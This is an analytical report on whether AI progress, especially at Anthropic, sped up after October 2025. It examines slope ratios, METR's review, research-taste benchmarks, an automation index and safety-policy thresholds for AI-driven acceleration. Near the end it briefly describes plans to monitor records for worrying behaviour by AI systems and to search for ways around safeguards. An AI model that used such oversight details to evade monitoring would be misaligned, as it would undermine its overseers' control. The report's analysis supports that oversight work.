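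The size of the speedup is uncertain. Estimates range from 40% in METR's series to nearly fourfold in the ECI without its oldest records, and a doubling is a reasonable middle figure. Part of the gain was also a jump. A line through the seven reasoning records up to October 2025 rises by about 13 points a year, but only about 10 without o1-mini. Later records raise the long-run figure to 14, but they may belong to a separate acceleration.

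The evidence dates the speedup to 2024, but not to a particular month. The main estimates fall between March and October, and the choice of a single date depends on whether the frontier jumped. If it did, September is a better choice than April, because it coincides with a known change in the models. No such change coincides with April, and the April estimate is precise mostly because its method ignores jumps.

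## Did progress speed up again after October 2025?

Anthropic's models have probably improved faster since October 2025 than before, but the evidence that the whole industry sped up at the same time is much weaker. The claim of a speedup started with one unusually strong model in April 2026. By November, METR had estimated Anthropic's new rate at about twice the old one, partly using scores that outsiders can't see.

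### The Mythos jump

Anthropic looks for an acceleration by fitting a two-piece line to its models' scores on AECI, its version of the ECI, and calculating the ratio of the two slopes, as hugobowne explains in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which scored well above the trend of its earlier models. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* calculates that Anthropic made more than eight months of progress in the two months after it released Claude Opus 4.6.

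A slope ratio that depends on a single new model is very sensitive to where the second piece starts. If it starts at Opus 4.6, it covers eight months of progress in two months, and the ratio is 4. If it starts six months before Mythos, the first four months ran at the old pace, so it covers twelve months of progress in six, and the ratio is 2. If it starts a year before Mythos, the ratio is 1.5.

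Forecasting AI Futures also converted the jump into METR's time horizon and got almost three doublings, which would raise Opus 4.6's 12 hours to 87. This is probably too high. At 14 ECI points a year, eight months of progress is about 9 points, which the formula of Ho and colleagues converts to two doublings, or about 50 hours. METR's own interval for an early version of Mythos Preview also ended lower, at 55 hours. In Anthropic's tests of research skills, Mythos Preview completed two of three AI research tasks that would take a person more than 40 hours. This also suggests a strong model, but three tasks are too few to measure a trend.

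Claude Opus 4.7 then scored close to the old trend line. The Mythos score was not necessarily a fluke, because Mythos may be a larger kind of model than Opus. A company that adds a larger size to its range gets a one-time gain, while its smaller models keep improving at the same rate as before. At that point, a frontier series would show a jump, but a trend through the Opus models would show no acceleration. A level shift was therefore the simplest explanation in the spring of 2026.

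### From 1.5 to 1.9

The estimates rose over the autumn. According to thezvi, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before METR's report, put the speedup at 1.5 or more. The card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7, and METR then estimated 1.9. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed the last increase to its inclusion of new models that Anthropic had not yet released.

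These three figures all compare recent Claude models with mostly the same older ones, so they confirm one another less than three separate studies would. An error in the older scores would affect all three. The increase in the estimated ratio is still some evidence against a one-time jump, because after such a jump the ratio should drift back towards 1 as more models arrive at the old pace. However, the newest models' scores came from a different source, Anthropic's internal tests of unreleased models, and this could have raised the ratio by itself.

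### What METR did

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, as a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews. They also saw test scores for internal models, records of training compute (the computing power used to train models), estimates of algorithmic progress, headcounts, staff surveys and forecasts for a future model. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive.

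Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. They still disagreed with one another, and METR said it would not be surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times. METR had not expected a clear acceleration. It argues that research runs into diminishing returns and that much of AI progress comes from growing computing power, so a company would have to increase its other inputs enormously to double the pace without growing compute any faster.

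The narrower range of 1.5 to 2.8 is the statistical interval around the AECI estimate of 1.9. It covers the scatter of the scores but not METR's analytical choices. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. A ratio of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. The choice of method therefore matters at least as much as the noise in the scores, and METR must also have used other evidence to reach its judgement of "around twice".

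Anthropic redacted most of that other evidence. METR gave the company a report of about 100 pages, and the public version leaves out key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of forecasts and possible bottlenecks. Even with the full data, researchers at METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it, because much of it had several plausible interpretations. In the statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing what drives the speedup would be commercially harmful and help other companies go faster.

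METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models, but it depended on the company's cooperation. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed the member's work. It acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions.

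### Why unreleased models raise the ratio

The new data came from three models known publicly only as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training them in July, August–September and September–October 2026.

These models help show whether Anthropic returned to its old pace after Mythos. If it did, its best score should have risen by about 7 points in the following six months, assuming an old rate of 14 points a year. At 1.9 times that rate, it should have risen by about 13. We can distinguish these cases with scores from late in the period, but couldn't with those of the public models of early summer.

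But adding internal models only at the end of a series can itself raise the ratio. Suppose a company improves at a steady pace, its internal models are four months ahead of its public ones, and the last three months of a one-year series contain only internal models. If the analyst dates these models by the end of training but all the older ones by release, a bent line fitted to the series gives a slope ratio of 1.2. This effect alone could explain the rise from 1.7 to 1.9. Anthropic knows when it finished training each of its older models, so it could remove the effect by using those dates throughout.

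The three internal models are also too close together in time to estimate a slope from them alone. If each score has an error of 2 points, the slope of a line through three models spread over about two and a half months has a standard error of roughly 13 points a year, which is as large as the acceleration itself. The evidence for a faster rate comes from how far these models lie above the earlier ones, so it depends on how well AECI compares new models with old ones. METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, which makes this comparison harder.

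### Why other companies' models lower it

METR's ratio falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR for the drop. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may be too low, which would make its recent progress look too fast. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the rivals' scores are a poorer guide to real ability.

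Public data suggest a third explanation, that Anthropic fell behind the industry and then caught up. Claude 3.5 Sonnet held the ECI record in June 2024, with 130.0. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, the company's best score was about 146.5, roughly 3.5 points below GPT-5's 150.0. Claude Fable 5 regained the record for Anthropic in June 2026, with 162.5.

| Points a year | June 2024 to September 2025 | September 2025 to June 2026 | Ratio |
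|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's best public score | 13 | 23 | 1.8 |
| Record across all companies | 16 | 18 | 1.15 |

The two rows share their first and last models, so Anthropic and the industry frontier made the same progress over the two years. The two ratios differ only because of Anthropic's position in September 2025. This supports nostalgebraist's suggestion that Anthropic's bend in late 2025 was a delayed version of the industry's bend in 2024.

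The result depends heavily on a few scores. If Sonnet 4.5's true score were 148.5 instead of 146.5, Anthropic's rates would be 14.5 points a year before the break and 20 after it, and the ratio would drop from 1.8 to 1.4. METR's explanation that the earlier scores are too low therefore requires only a small error, if that error is near the break.

Catching up is easier than leading in some ways, because a company can learn from its rivals' products and publications and hire their staff. But catching up can't explain progress a company makes after taking the lead. If Anthropic's internal models kept improving at the new rate from the summer of 2026 onwards, they did so while at or near the front of the field. Their redacted scores are therefore more important than any of the public ones.

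### The frontier across all companies

The industry's record rose slightly faster after October 2025, but not by enough to establish a second turning point. A line fitted to the 13 records from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5, with a bend on 7 October 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5 Pro, rises 12.6 points a year before the bend and 17.0 after it. The later slope is 1.35 times the earlier one, close to METR's figure for all developers.

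The bend lowers the sum of squared errors from 14.9 to 10.8. It adds one parameter, so the test statistic is

F = (14.9 − 10.8) / (10.8 / 10) = 3.8

The bend falls short of the 5% threshold of 5.0 even if the analyst chose the date in advance, and it would fall further short after a correction for searching for the date. A straight line with a slope of 14 points a year, starting with the first reasoning models, still adequately describes the period to June 2026.

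With separate lines fitted before and after October 2025, the later line rises by about 18 points a year, 1.4 times as fast as the earlier one. This ratio depends a good deal on o1-mini, the first of the 13 records. Leaving it out increases the ratio to 1.8, because the earlier rate then no longer includes the jump that came with reasoning models.

The evidence became stronger in November, when Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, a gain of 11.5 points over Fable 5 in about five months. That is equivalent to 24 to 29 points a year, depending on the day in November. One score can't establish a rate, and some of the gain may come from Epoch AI's new statistical method. If none of it does, the case for an acceleration across the industry will be considerably stronger.

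Part of any industry-wide speedup may reflect a change in which companies lead. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found a similar effect in the revenue of leading AI companies, which grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic about 10-fold, so total growth accelerated as Anthropic's share rose. Todd argued that the real test of a lasting speedup in AI revenue would be whether Anthropic kept up its old growth rate once it earned most of that revenue. The capability frontier needs a similar test because Anthropic's models now set some of the records.

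### A jump or a faster rate?

A one-time jump at Mythos would raise the slope ratio even if Anthropic's pace never changed. Suppose the jump was worth six months of progress, which is the eight months minus the two that the old trend would have delivered anyway. With evenly spread scores, a line that bends in October 2025 would give a ratio of about 1.6 after one year. That is inside METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 but below its central estimate of 1.9. The jump would have to be worth almost ten months to produce a ratio of 1.9 by itself.

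The scores since Mythos make a jump alone unlikely, because even dprkay's redrawn chart, which allows for a jump, needs a faster rate afterwards. A jump followed by a faster rate best fits the present evidence. The true change in rate may then be smaller than 1.9, because the jump accounts for part of that figure.

More data will show which account is right, because from now on the ratio will differ from one account to another. In this table, every account gives a ratio of 1.9 after one year. The jump comes six months after October 2025, and the analyst refits the same bent line each year.

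| Years after October 2025 | One jump, old rate afterwards | Lasting change of rate | Steadily rising rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 3.7 |

A quicker test uses only models newer than Mythos. By October 2027, eighteen months after Mythos was announced, the best score should be about 21 points above Mythos's if the old rate of 14 points a year has resumed, and about 40 points above it if the rate is 1.9 times as high. That difference is larger than any plausible error in the scores. But if Anthropic deliberately slowed its work in 2027, the series would bend back down, and the lower score would look like support for a one-time jump.

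A second jump would also be useful evidence. If new and larger kinds of model arrive regularly, each bringing a jump followed by a quiet period, the long-run pace includes the jumps, and treating each one as a separate level shift would miss a real change in the average rate. Two or three such models would be enough to show whether the gaps between them are getting shorter.

### How much of the speedup is due to AI?

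A slope ratio can indicate whether progress sped up, but not why. It would be the same whether the cause was better AI assistance, more staff, a new training method or faster hardware.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. Compute may still contribute substantially to progress, but a company that multiplies its compute by the same factor each year gets a steady gain from it. Compute would make progress speed up only if that factor rose.

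METR guesses, with a great deal of uncertainty, that AI accounts for roughly 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one and the contributions add together, AI supplies 0.72 of the extra 0.9. Without the added help its researchers now get from AI, Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before.

The 80% figure applies to October 2026, not to the start of the acceleration. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. AI's contribution grew later, so the break on the chart may have a different cause from today's faster pace. This is also a reason to doubt that October 2025 was a clean break. If AI's help improves with each new model, progress should accelerate gradually, but fitting a line with one bend would still give the acceleration a single date.

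Estimates of how much AI helps individual researchers vary enormously, mainly because they measure different things:

- *My picture of the present in AI*, which appeared just before the Mythos announcement, puts the speedup in research engineering at 1.4 times at the start of 2026, rising to about 1.6 at OpenAI and Anthropic.
- Kwa (2026) starts from Anthropic's statement that its staff merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If each line was worth as much as before, standard economic models all imply that coding agents at least doubled a researcher's output. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree.
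- In informal polls at Anthropic, staff who used the best internal model said that it made them about 12 times as productive. A few months earlier they had given half that figure for Claude Mythos 5.

METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because staff answered with little effort and a company doesn't speed up as much as its individual researchers. If AI makes coding eight times as fast, a researcher who spent half the week coding still needs 56% of the week to do the same work, so their output rises only 1.8-fold. The company's progress may speed up even less if researchers spend the saved time waiting for experiments. The amount of code is also an unreliable measure of output, since AI agents may write longer programs for the same task.

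METR (2026) had already criticised an Anthropic survey in May, when it reviewed the company's February Risk Report. The report relied on the survey to argue that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research. METR objected to the small sample and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large speedup before AI could do all of the research itself. By METR's later account, this is roughly what happened, since the gains at Anthropic came mainly from AI assisting researchers rather than working alone.

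In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, which gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

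The difference between "not yet 2" and 1.97 is statistically trivial, because no available method can measure the ratio to within 0.1. It matters only because Anthropic's safety policy attaches consequences to a stated rate of progress.

### Does the speedup extend beyond benchmarks?

METR says it may have overestimated the acceleration, partly because AECI consists mostly of tasks whose results are easy to check. AI also helps most with such tasks, because a researcher or a program can quickly reject a bad answer. If Anthropic trained its models more heavily on them after October 2025, AECI would rise faster than the models' general ability. METR also says that causes other than AI may explain more of the change, and that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal earlier rate was 20% higher than the scores suggest, for example, the ratio would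 be 1.6 instead of 1.9.

METR also gives reasons why its estimate may be too low. Some growth rates appear to have risen again recently, automating more research tasks could speed up progress further, and AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' practical effects. The last reason conflicts with Naam's argument that benchmarks overstate progress because their designers choose neat tasks that a program can mark. Naam bases this criticism on OpenAI's record of real research tasks.

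Neither side has the data to settle this. Naam uses almost no Anthropic figures because the company has not published comparable ones, while METR's evidence about practical effects comes from inside Anthropic. Real work may have sped up at Anthropic and not at OpenAI, or both companies may have made steady progress on real work while Anthropic's test scores began rising faster.

McCandlish announced in November that Anthropic would, within weeks, publish its own analysis of its rate of progress. To help date a turning point, the analysis would need to include the scores and completion dates of Anthropic's internal models, including the older ones. Outsiders could then repeat the fit, allow for a jump at Mythos, and check whether the ratio stays near 1.9. A record of the length of real tasks Claude completes inside the company, in the form OpenAI has published, would allow the same comparison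 for practical work.

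## Can other indicators give earlier warning?

No public indicator clearly turned before Anthropic's models began to improve faster in October 2025. Some may still turn before the next change, but nobody can say how far ahead, because analysts estimate lead times from past turning points and AI has had two at most.

### What an AI leading index would contain

The OECD accepts a series as a leading component only if there is an economic reason for it to turn early. An AI series would usually turn early because it measures something companies need before they can build a better model, such as computing power, money or help with research. Test scores move with capability, and revenue, adoption and employment should follow once customers have had time to use the new models.

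| Candidate | Expected timing | Reason | Behaviour around October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Leading | Companies need computing power before they can train | Not the cause of the speedup, according to METR |
| Scores of unreleased models | Leading for the public frontier | Companies finish models before releasing them | Little public data |
| Research taste | Leading | Better experiments speed up later research | Break in December 2025 |
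| Share of research led by AI | Leading | AI help today should produce better models later | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August |
| Staff surveys and code counts | Leading or coincident | Staff notice AI's help before it shows in finished models | Few comparable readings |
| ECI and log time horizon | Coincident | They measure capability itself | Small and uncertain rise in the ECI's rate |
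| Revenue, adoption, employment | Lagging | Customers respond after release | Revenue growth rose from 2024 to 2026 |

An early-warning index that relied on training compute would probably have missed the latest speedup, even though compute looks like the obvious first component. Revenue is hard to classify as a leading or lagging indicator. It should lag behind capability, but Todd points out that higher revenue also pays for more compute, so a rise in revenue could follow one turning point and help to cause the next.

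*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for companies, governments and outside researchers to track. It treats tests of research ability as leading indicators of whether AI could automate AI research. Other metrics show how far AI has done so in practice. These include how researchers divide their time, how many researchers a company employs, and how much of its research budget goes to capital rather than staff. The paper recommends using the metrics together because none tracks automation perfectly.

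Turning such a list into one number, as the Conference Board does, would require a long run of regular figures to set the weights, but most of these metrics have no public history. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes the available information as almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could report the sensitive metrics to governments in confidence, possibly as industry-wide totals.

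### Research taste

Research taste is the ability to pick good problems, design informative experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. If AI models improve at this, companies should get more progress out of the same computing power, so an improvement in their taste could come before a general speedup.

In *TasteVal*, Oliver Jaffe and Dane Sherburn measure the experimental part of taste with eight AI research problems. The model under test describes each experiment in words. A second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single chip and reports the results, so the score doesn't depend on the tested model's coding skill. An attempt ends after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours overall. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same limits, and the best human attempt at each problem serves as the baseline.

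The main result is a compute multiplier. If the expert needed 40 hours of chip time to reach a score and the model needed 20, the model's multiplier is 2. If the model spends all 40 hours reaching a score that the expert reached in 10, its multiplier is 0.25. GPT-4 averaged 0.03, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 0.12, and Claude Opus 5.5, the best model tested, averaged 2.30 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

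To look for a break, Jaffe and Sherburn fitted separate lines to the logarithm of the multiplier before and after each release date that left at least three models on either side. The F statistic peaked at 26.5 for 11 December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2. Fewer than one in 1,000 of their resampled series without a break gave an F that large. The multiplier doubled every 14.0 months before the break (95% interval 6.6 to 54) and every 3.0 months afterwards (1.7 to 5.0).

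A change in which companies' models they tested doesn't explain this. Five of the six models before the break came from OpenAI, and six of the eleven from GPT-5.2 onwards came from Anthropic, but OpenAI's models alone show the same pattern. Their multiplier doubled about every 13 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and about every 3.5 months from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6 Astra. A one-time jump doesn't explain it either, because forcing the two lines to meet at the break slightly shortens the later doubling time, to 2.5 months.

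The choice of scale matters more. Jaffe and Sherburn also compared the models' final scores with the experts', ignoring how quickly the models reached them. This performance multiplier doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no significant break (p = 0.12). The two measures can diverge because the last improvements usually take the longest. Suppose an expert reaches a score of 0.7 after 10 hours, 0.9 after 20 and 1.0 after 40. Three successive models that finish with those scores after 40 hours have compute multipliers of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The compute multiplier doubles with each new model, while the gain in the final score shrinks from 0.2 to 0.1.

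The compute multiplier is the more relevant of the two for predicting the speed of research, because it shows how much a laboratory could save on experiments, but it is weaker evidence of a general turning point. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the multiplier doubled with every 15.7 ECI points before GPT-5.2 and with every 4.6 points afterwards. Combined with the doubling times, these figures imply that the tested models' ECI scores rose by 13.5 points a year before the break and 18.4 after it. This is a 1.4-fold acceleration, similar to the one in the industry record. Most of the nearly fivefold acceleration in taste therefore came from larger gains in taste for each ECI point.

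The trend may also not last, because further gains may require deeper ideas. In a sample of 540 final submissions, Jaffe and Sherburn found none that relied on a newly invented component. The models mostly tuned or combined known methods. The problems are also easier to score than most real research. When the researchers hid the scoring method for four problems, the multipliers of two Claude models fell by roughly half, but the drop was not statistically significant with so few problems.

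*TasteVal* could not have given a warning in December 2025, because the model that runs its experiments came out in 2026. Even if the benchmark had existed, the search for a break needs three models on each side, so it could not have found one at GPT-5.2 before March 2026. At that point, the third model on the later side was GPT-5.4, which scored lower than GPT-5.2, so the data would have suggested a jump with no faster growth after it. The benchmark could give reasonably prompt results for future models. The median attempt takes two days, and testing Opus 5.5 cost about $12,000.

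### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

The second candidate is an index of how much AI research AI already does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced it in September 2026. The index uses Epoch AI's scale from AL0, where AI plays no part in a task, to AL5, where it works without any human. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led under 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. By August, more than 90% of the work had reached at least AL3, and none had reached AL5.

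Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 tasks found in its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). It sorted the tasks into a hierarchy of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation.

A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months looks like a turning point, but steady progress could produce it. Suppose the level of automation varies between tasks along a bell curve with a standard deviation of half a level, and the average rises by 0.88 levels every six months:

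| Month | Average level | Share at AL4 or above |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 1.92 | 0.0% |
| February 2026 | 2.80 | 0.8% |
| August 2026 | 3.68 | 26% |
| February 2027 | 4.56 | 87% |

The average level never speeds up, yet the share of tasks led by AI seems to rise sharply in 2026. The curve also puts 91% of tasks at AL3 or above in August 2026, which matches Anthropic's figure. Other curves would fit as well, so this doesn't prove that automation rose steadily, but it does mean that the 26% figure can't date a change of pace. A better series would be the average level, or the share of tasks at every level, which would show how the whole distribution moved.

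The index also has a short history. The chart described in Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026) begins in August 2025, two months before the break in AECI. If Anthropic also used its July 2026 task list for earlier months, it left out work that staff had stopped doing by July 2026. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method across laboratories. A newer Claude that rated tasks more generously would raise the index without any change in how people work.

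Anthropic plans to publish the figures regularly and let independent evaluators monitor them. It should keep the task list and the rating model fixed, or re-rate some earlier months whenever it changes either, as a statistical office does when it links two versions of a price index.

### Staff surveys and code counts

Surveys are quick and cheap, and staff may notice that AI has become more useful months before any new model comes out. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had saturated by February 2026, so the company judged what Claude Opus 4.6 could do mainly from a survey of 16 employees.

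A survey of sixteen people is far too small to detect a change. If four of them say that a model could do an entry-level researcher's job, the 95% interval for the share of all staff who would agree runs from 7% to 52%. A larger sample would narrow the interval but not correct a shared bias. In its May review, METR also objected to the framing of the questions and cited its own earlier research showing how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

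A biased survey could still reveal a turning point if the bias stayed constant. In Anthropic's informal polls, the productivity gain that staff reported rose from about 6 times to about 12. But the staff were rating different models, and two readings can't show a change in a trend.

Even accurate answers would be hard to convert into a pace of progress. Anthropic estimated that overall progress would double only when the productivity gain from AI was roughly ten times what the company had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this. If the observed gain was 4x, as in the title, Anthropic's estimate comes to about 40x. Redwood's paper guesses that progress would double once AI made researchers about 5x as fast, and it reads the AI Futures Project's forecasting model as implying about 8x. The table applies each view to the polls,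 assuming that staff reported a true gain in speed and that progress rises as a fixed power of that gain.

| Gain needed to double progress | Pace if the true gain is 6 times | Pace if it is 12 times |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times (Redwood Research) | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| 8 times (AI Futures model) | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 40 times (Anthropic) | 1.4 | 1.6 |

Code counts don't rely on self-reports, but the eightfold rise in merged code at Anthropic need not mean eight times as much research. According to a comment on the post by Kwa, if coding took half of a researcher's time and every project needed the same mix of coding and other work, even instant coding could only double the number of projects and the amount of code. An eightfold rise therefore means researchers now write more code per project, either because code can replace other work or because they no longer try to limit how much they write.

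### Comparing the dates

None of the three candidates turned before AECI.

| Series | Date of the change | After October 2025 by |
|---|---|---|
| TasteVal's compute multiplier | December 2025 | 2 months |
| Share of research led by AI | Between February and August 2026 | 4 to 10 months |
| Staff polls and code counts | Too few readings to date | – |

The two-month gap for TasteVal means very little. When Jaffe and Sherburn resampled their problems and attempts, the break stayed at GPT-5.2 in only 48% of cases. It moved to GPT-5.4 (March 2026) in 20%, and to Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) or Claude Opus 4.7 (April 2026) in most of the rest. The date for AECI is uncertain too, particularly if AI's help grew gradually.

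Suppose two series turn on the same day, and an analyst estimates each date with a standard error of three months and independent errors. The gap between the estimates then has a standard error of 4.2 months. The series will appear to turn at least two months apart 64% of the time, and at least six months apart 16% of the time. An indicator that truly leads by six months would appear to lag in about one case in 13.

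More turning points would average out these errors. With one turning point, the 90% interval for the lead is about 7 months either side of the estimate. Narrowing it to 2 months either side would take about 12 turning points, even if the true lead were the same each time. Stock and Watson had 16 American turning points.

### How easily an indicator matches two dates

With only two turning points, an analyst who tries enough indicators will almost certainly find one that seems to have predicted both. Suppose AI progress turned once in each of two 18-month periods, at least six months after the period began. Twenty indicators have nothing to do with AI, and each turns once per period in a random month. An indicator passes if it turns between one and six months before AI progress does. Its chance is 6 in 18, or one third, in each period and one ninth in both. The chance that at least one of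 the twenty passes both times is

1 − (8/9)^20 = 91%

and on average about two of them will.

| Turning points to match | One unrelated indicator | At least one of twenty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 91% |
| 3 | 3.7% | 53% |
| 4 | 1.2% | 22% |
| 6 | 0.1% | 3% |

Requiring a lead of six to nine months, the range the OECD looks for, only lowers the 91% to 64%. Naming one indicator in advance works much better, because an unrelated series then has only a one-in-three chance of passing at the next turning point. A good reason to expect the indicator to lead also helps, although people can usually think of one after seeing the data.

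Dating each company's turning points separately would also give more cases. OpenAI's in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025 would count as two, and Google's and the Chinese developers' could add more. These cases would not be independent, since companies adopt one another's methods, but an indicator that turned ahead of several companies' series would be more convincing than one that turned ahead of a single industry series.

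### Delays that companies can measure directly

The delay between finishing a model and releasing it can be measured without waiting for turning points, because each release adds an observation. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July 2026, and it was still unreleased when METR reported in November. Anyone who saw its score in July would have been more than three months ahead of the public record.

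Scores of unreleased models are therefore the most dependable early warning for governments and others who otherwise see only public releases. They can fail if a company changes its release schedule or withholds a model. They also cannot be used to predict a change inside the laboratory, because they are the coincident series there. Predicting such a change would require an earlier indicator, such as the automation of research.

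Looking for particular obstacles may make a slowdown easier to anticipate than waiting for an index to fall. METR looked for limits in algorithms, computing power and data that would hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months. Infobae reports that METR found no evidence of major limits, but that its understanding of them changed several times during the project and it has no confidence in the conclusion.

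### How forecasters use these signals

Forecasters often put such evidence into a model of how AI research works, and the lead time then comes from the model's assumptions. The AI Futures Project's model, for example, includes the rate at which research taste improves with general capability. Under the settings that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the project's forecasters, used in August 2026, taste doubles with about every 8 ECI points. The median simulation reaches superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) in mid-2030. In 51% of simulations, gains in taste alone are enough to make each doubling of research speed come faster than the last.

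*TasteVal* replaces the 8 points with its own estimate of 4.6, which moves the median date to late 2028 and raises the 51% to 88%. Jaffe and Sherburn call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that the new trend continues, that problem selection improves as fast as experimental design, and that results from a single chip carry over to the largest training runs. The 95% interval for their estimate runs from 3.1 to 8.8 points, which includes Kokotajlo's original 8. The benchmark alone is therefore no firm reason to abandon the August settings, although it makes faster values more plausible.

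Policy analysts more often propose triggers. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) consider AI's acceleration of AI research the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains in capability. They recommend following several indicators in real time because annual assessments could be too slow. One of their suggested triggers for rethinking long timelines is AI substantially automating more than 50% of AI research. On Anthropic's index, AI research had passed that threshold by August 2026 if AL3 counts as substantial automation, but was only about halfway to it if AL4 is required.

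Before METR's report, forecasters drew very different expectations from the same public signals. According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. thezvi had already come to expect much faster progress, because people inside the laboratories had been saying for months that it was speeding up, and so made only minor changes after the report.

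## What rule should decide that a turning point has occurred?

Declaring a turning point in AI progress can have consequences for AI companies. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have each published a safety policy with a threshold for AI-driven acceleration, and a company that crosses its threshold is meant to tighten its security or oversight. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), the leading developers accepted such policies under the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and laws in the European Union and California increasingly require them.

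Anthropic's plans are the most detailed. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes how, at its threshold, the company intends to record critical AI development work and use AI to search the records for security threats and for worrying behaviour by staff or AI systems. It also intends to test its models' alignment systematically, and aims to find more ways around its own safeguards than all the participants in its bug-bounty programmes combined. Anthropic offers stricter measures only as recommendations for the whole industry, saying it can't commit to following them alone.

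### The companies' thresholds

| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Responsible Scaling Policy, April 2026 | Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 |
| Pace | "double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities" | "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates" | "in 1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024" |
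| Baseline | Pace expected without significant AI contributions | Historical rates | 2024 |
| Duration | Not stated separately | Not stated | Several months |
| Role of AI | Plausibly a substantial part of the doubling | The company used the model to speed up development | The model causes the improvement |

Anthropic defines doubling the pace of progress as making two years of baseline progress in one. If a normal year brings three times as much computing power and training methods three times as efficient, the combined gain is ninefold. A doubled pace would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain. Anthropic distinguishes this from doubling researchers' productivity.

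OpenAI gives the example of repeating the step from o1 to o3 in four weeks. That step was 4.4 points on the ECI, so making it in four weeks would be a pace of about 57 points a year, or four times the recent trend of 14.

Anthropic has updated its threshold for automating AI research since April, and its *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists the update among its policy changes. According to Zinner, the current policy has a second baseline, the fastest extended progress that Anthropic has observed without significant AI contributions. This can raise the threshold. If progress without AI's help normally runs at 10 points a year but once ran at 14 for a long period, doubling requires 28 points a year instead of 20.

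### A common threshold

Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum threshold that all three companies could accept, though each could adopt a stricter one. A company crosses the threshold when a model makes progress at least five times faster than the trend for at least three months.

They chose OpenAI's multiple because it is the hardest to reach. Five times the normal pace for three months gives 15 months of progress. If the company then returned to its normal pace for the other nine months, it would make 24 months of progress in the year, which meets Anthropic's definition of doubling. It also fits Google's wording, which contains no number.

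The test uses ECI scores:

r = (C_new − C_old) / (t_new − t_old)

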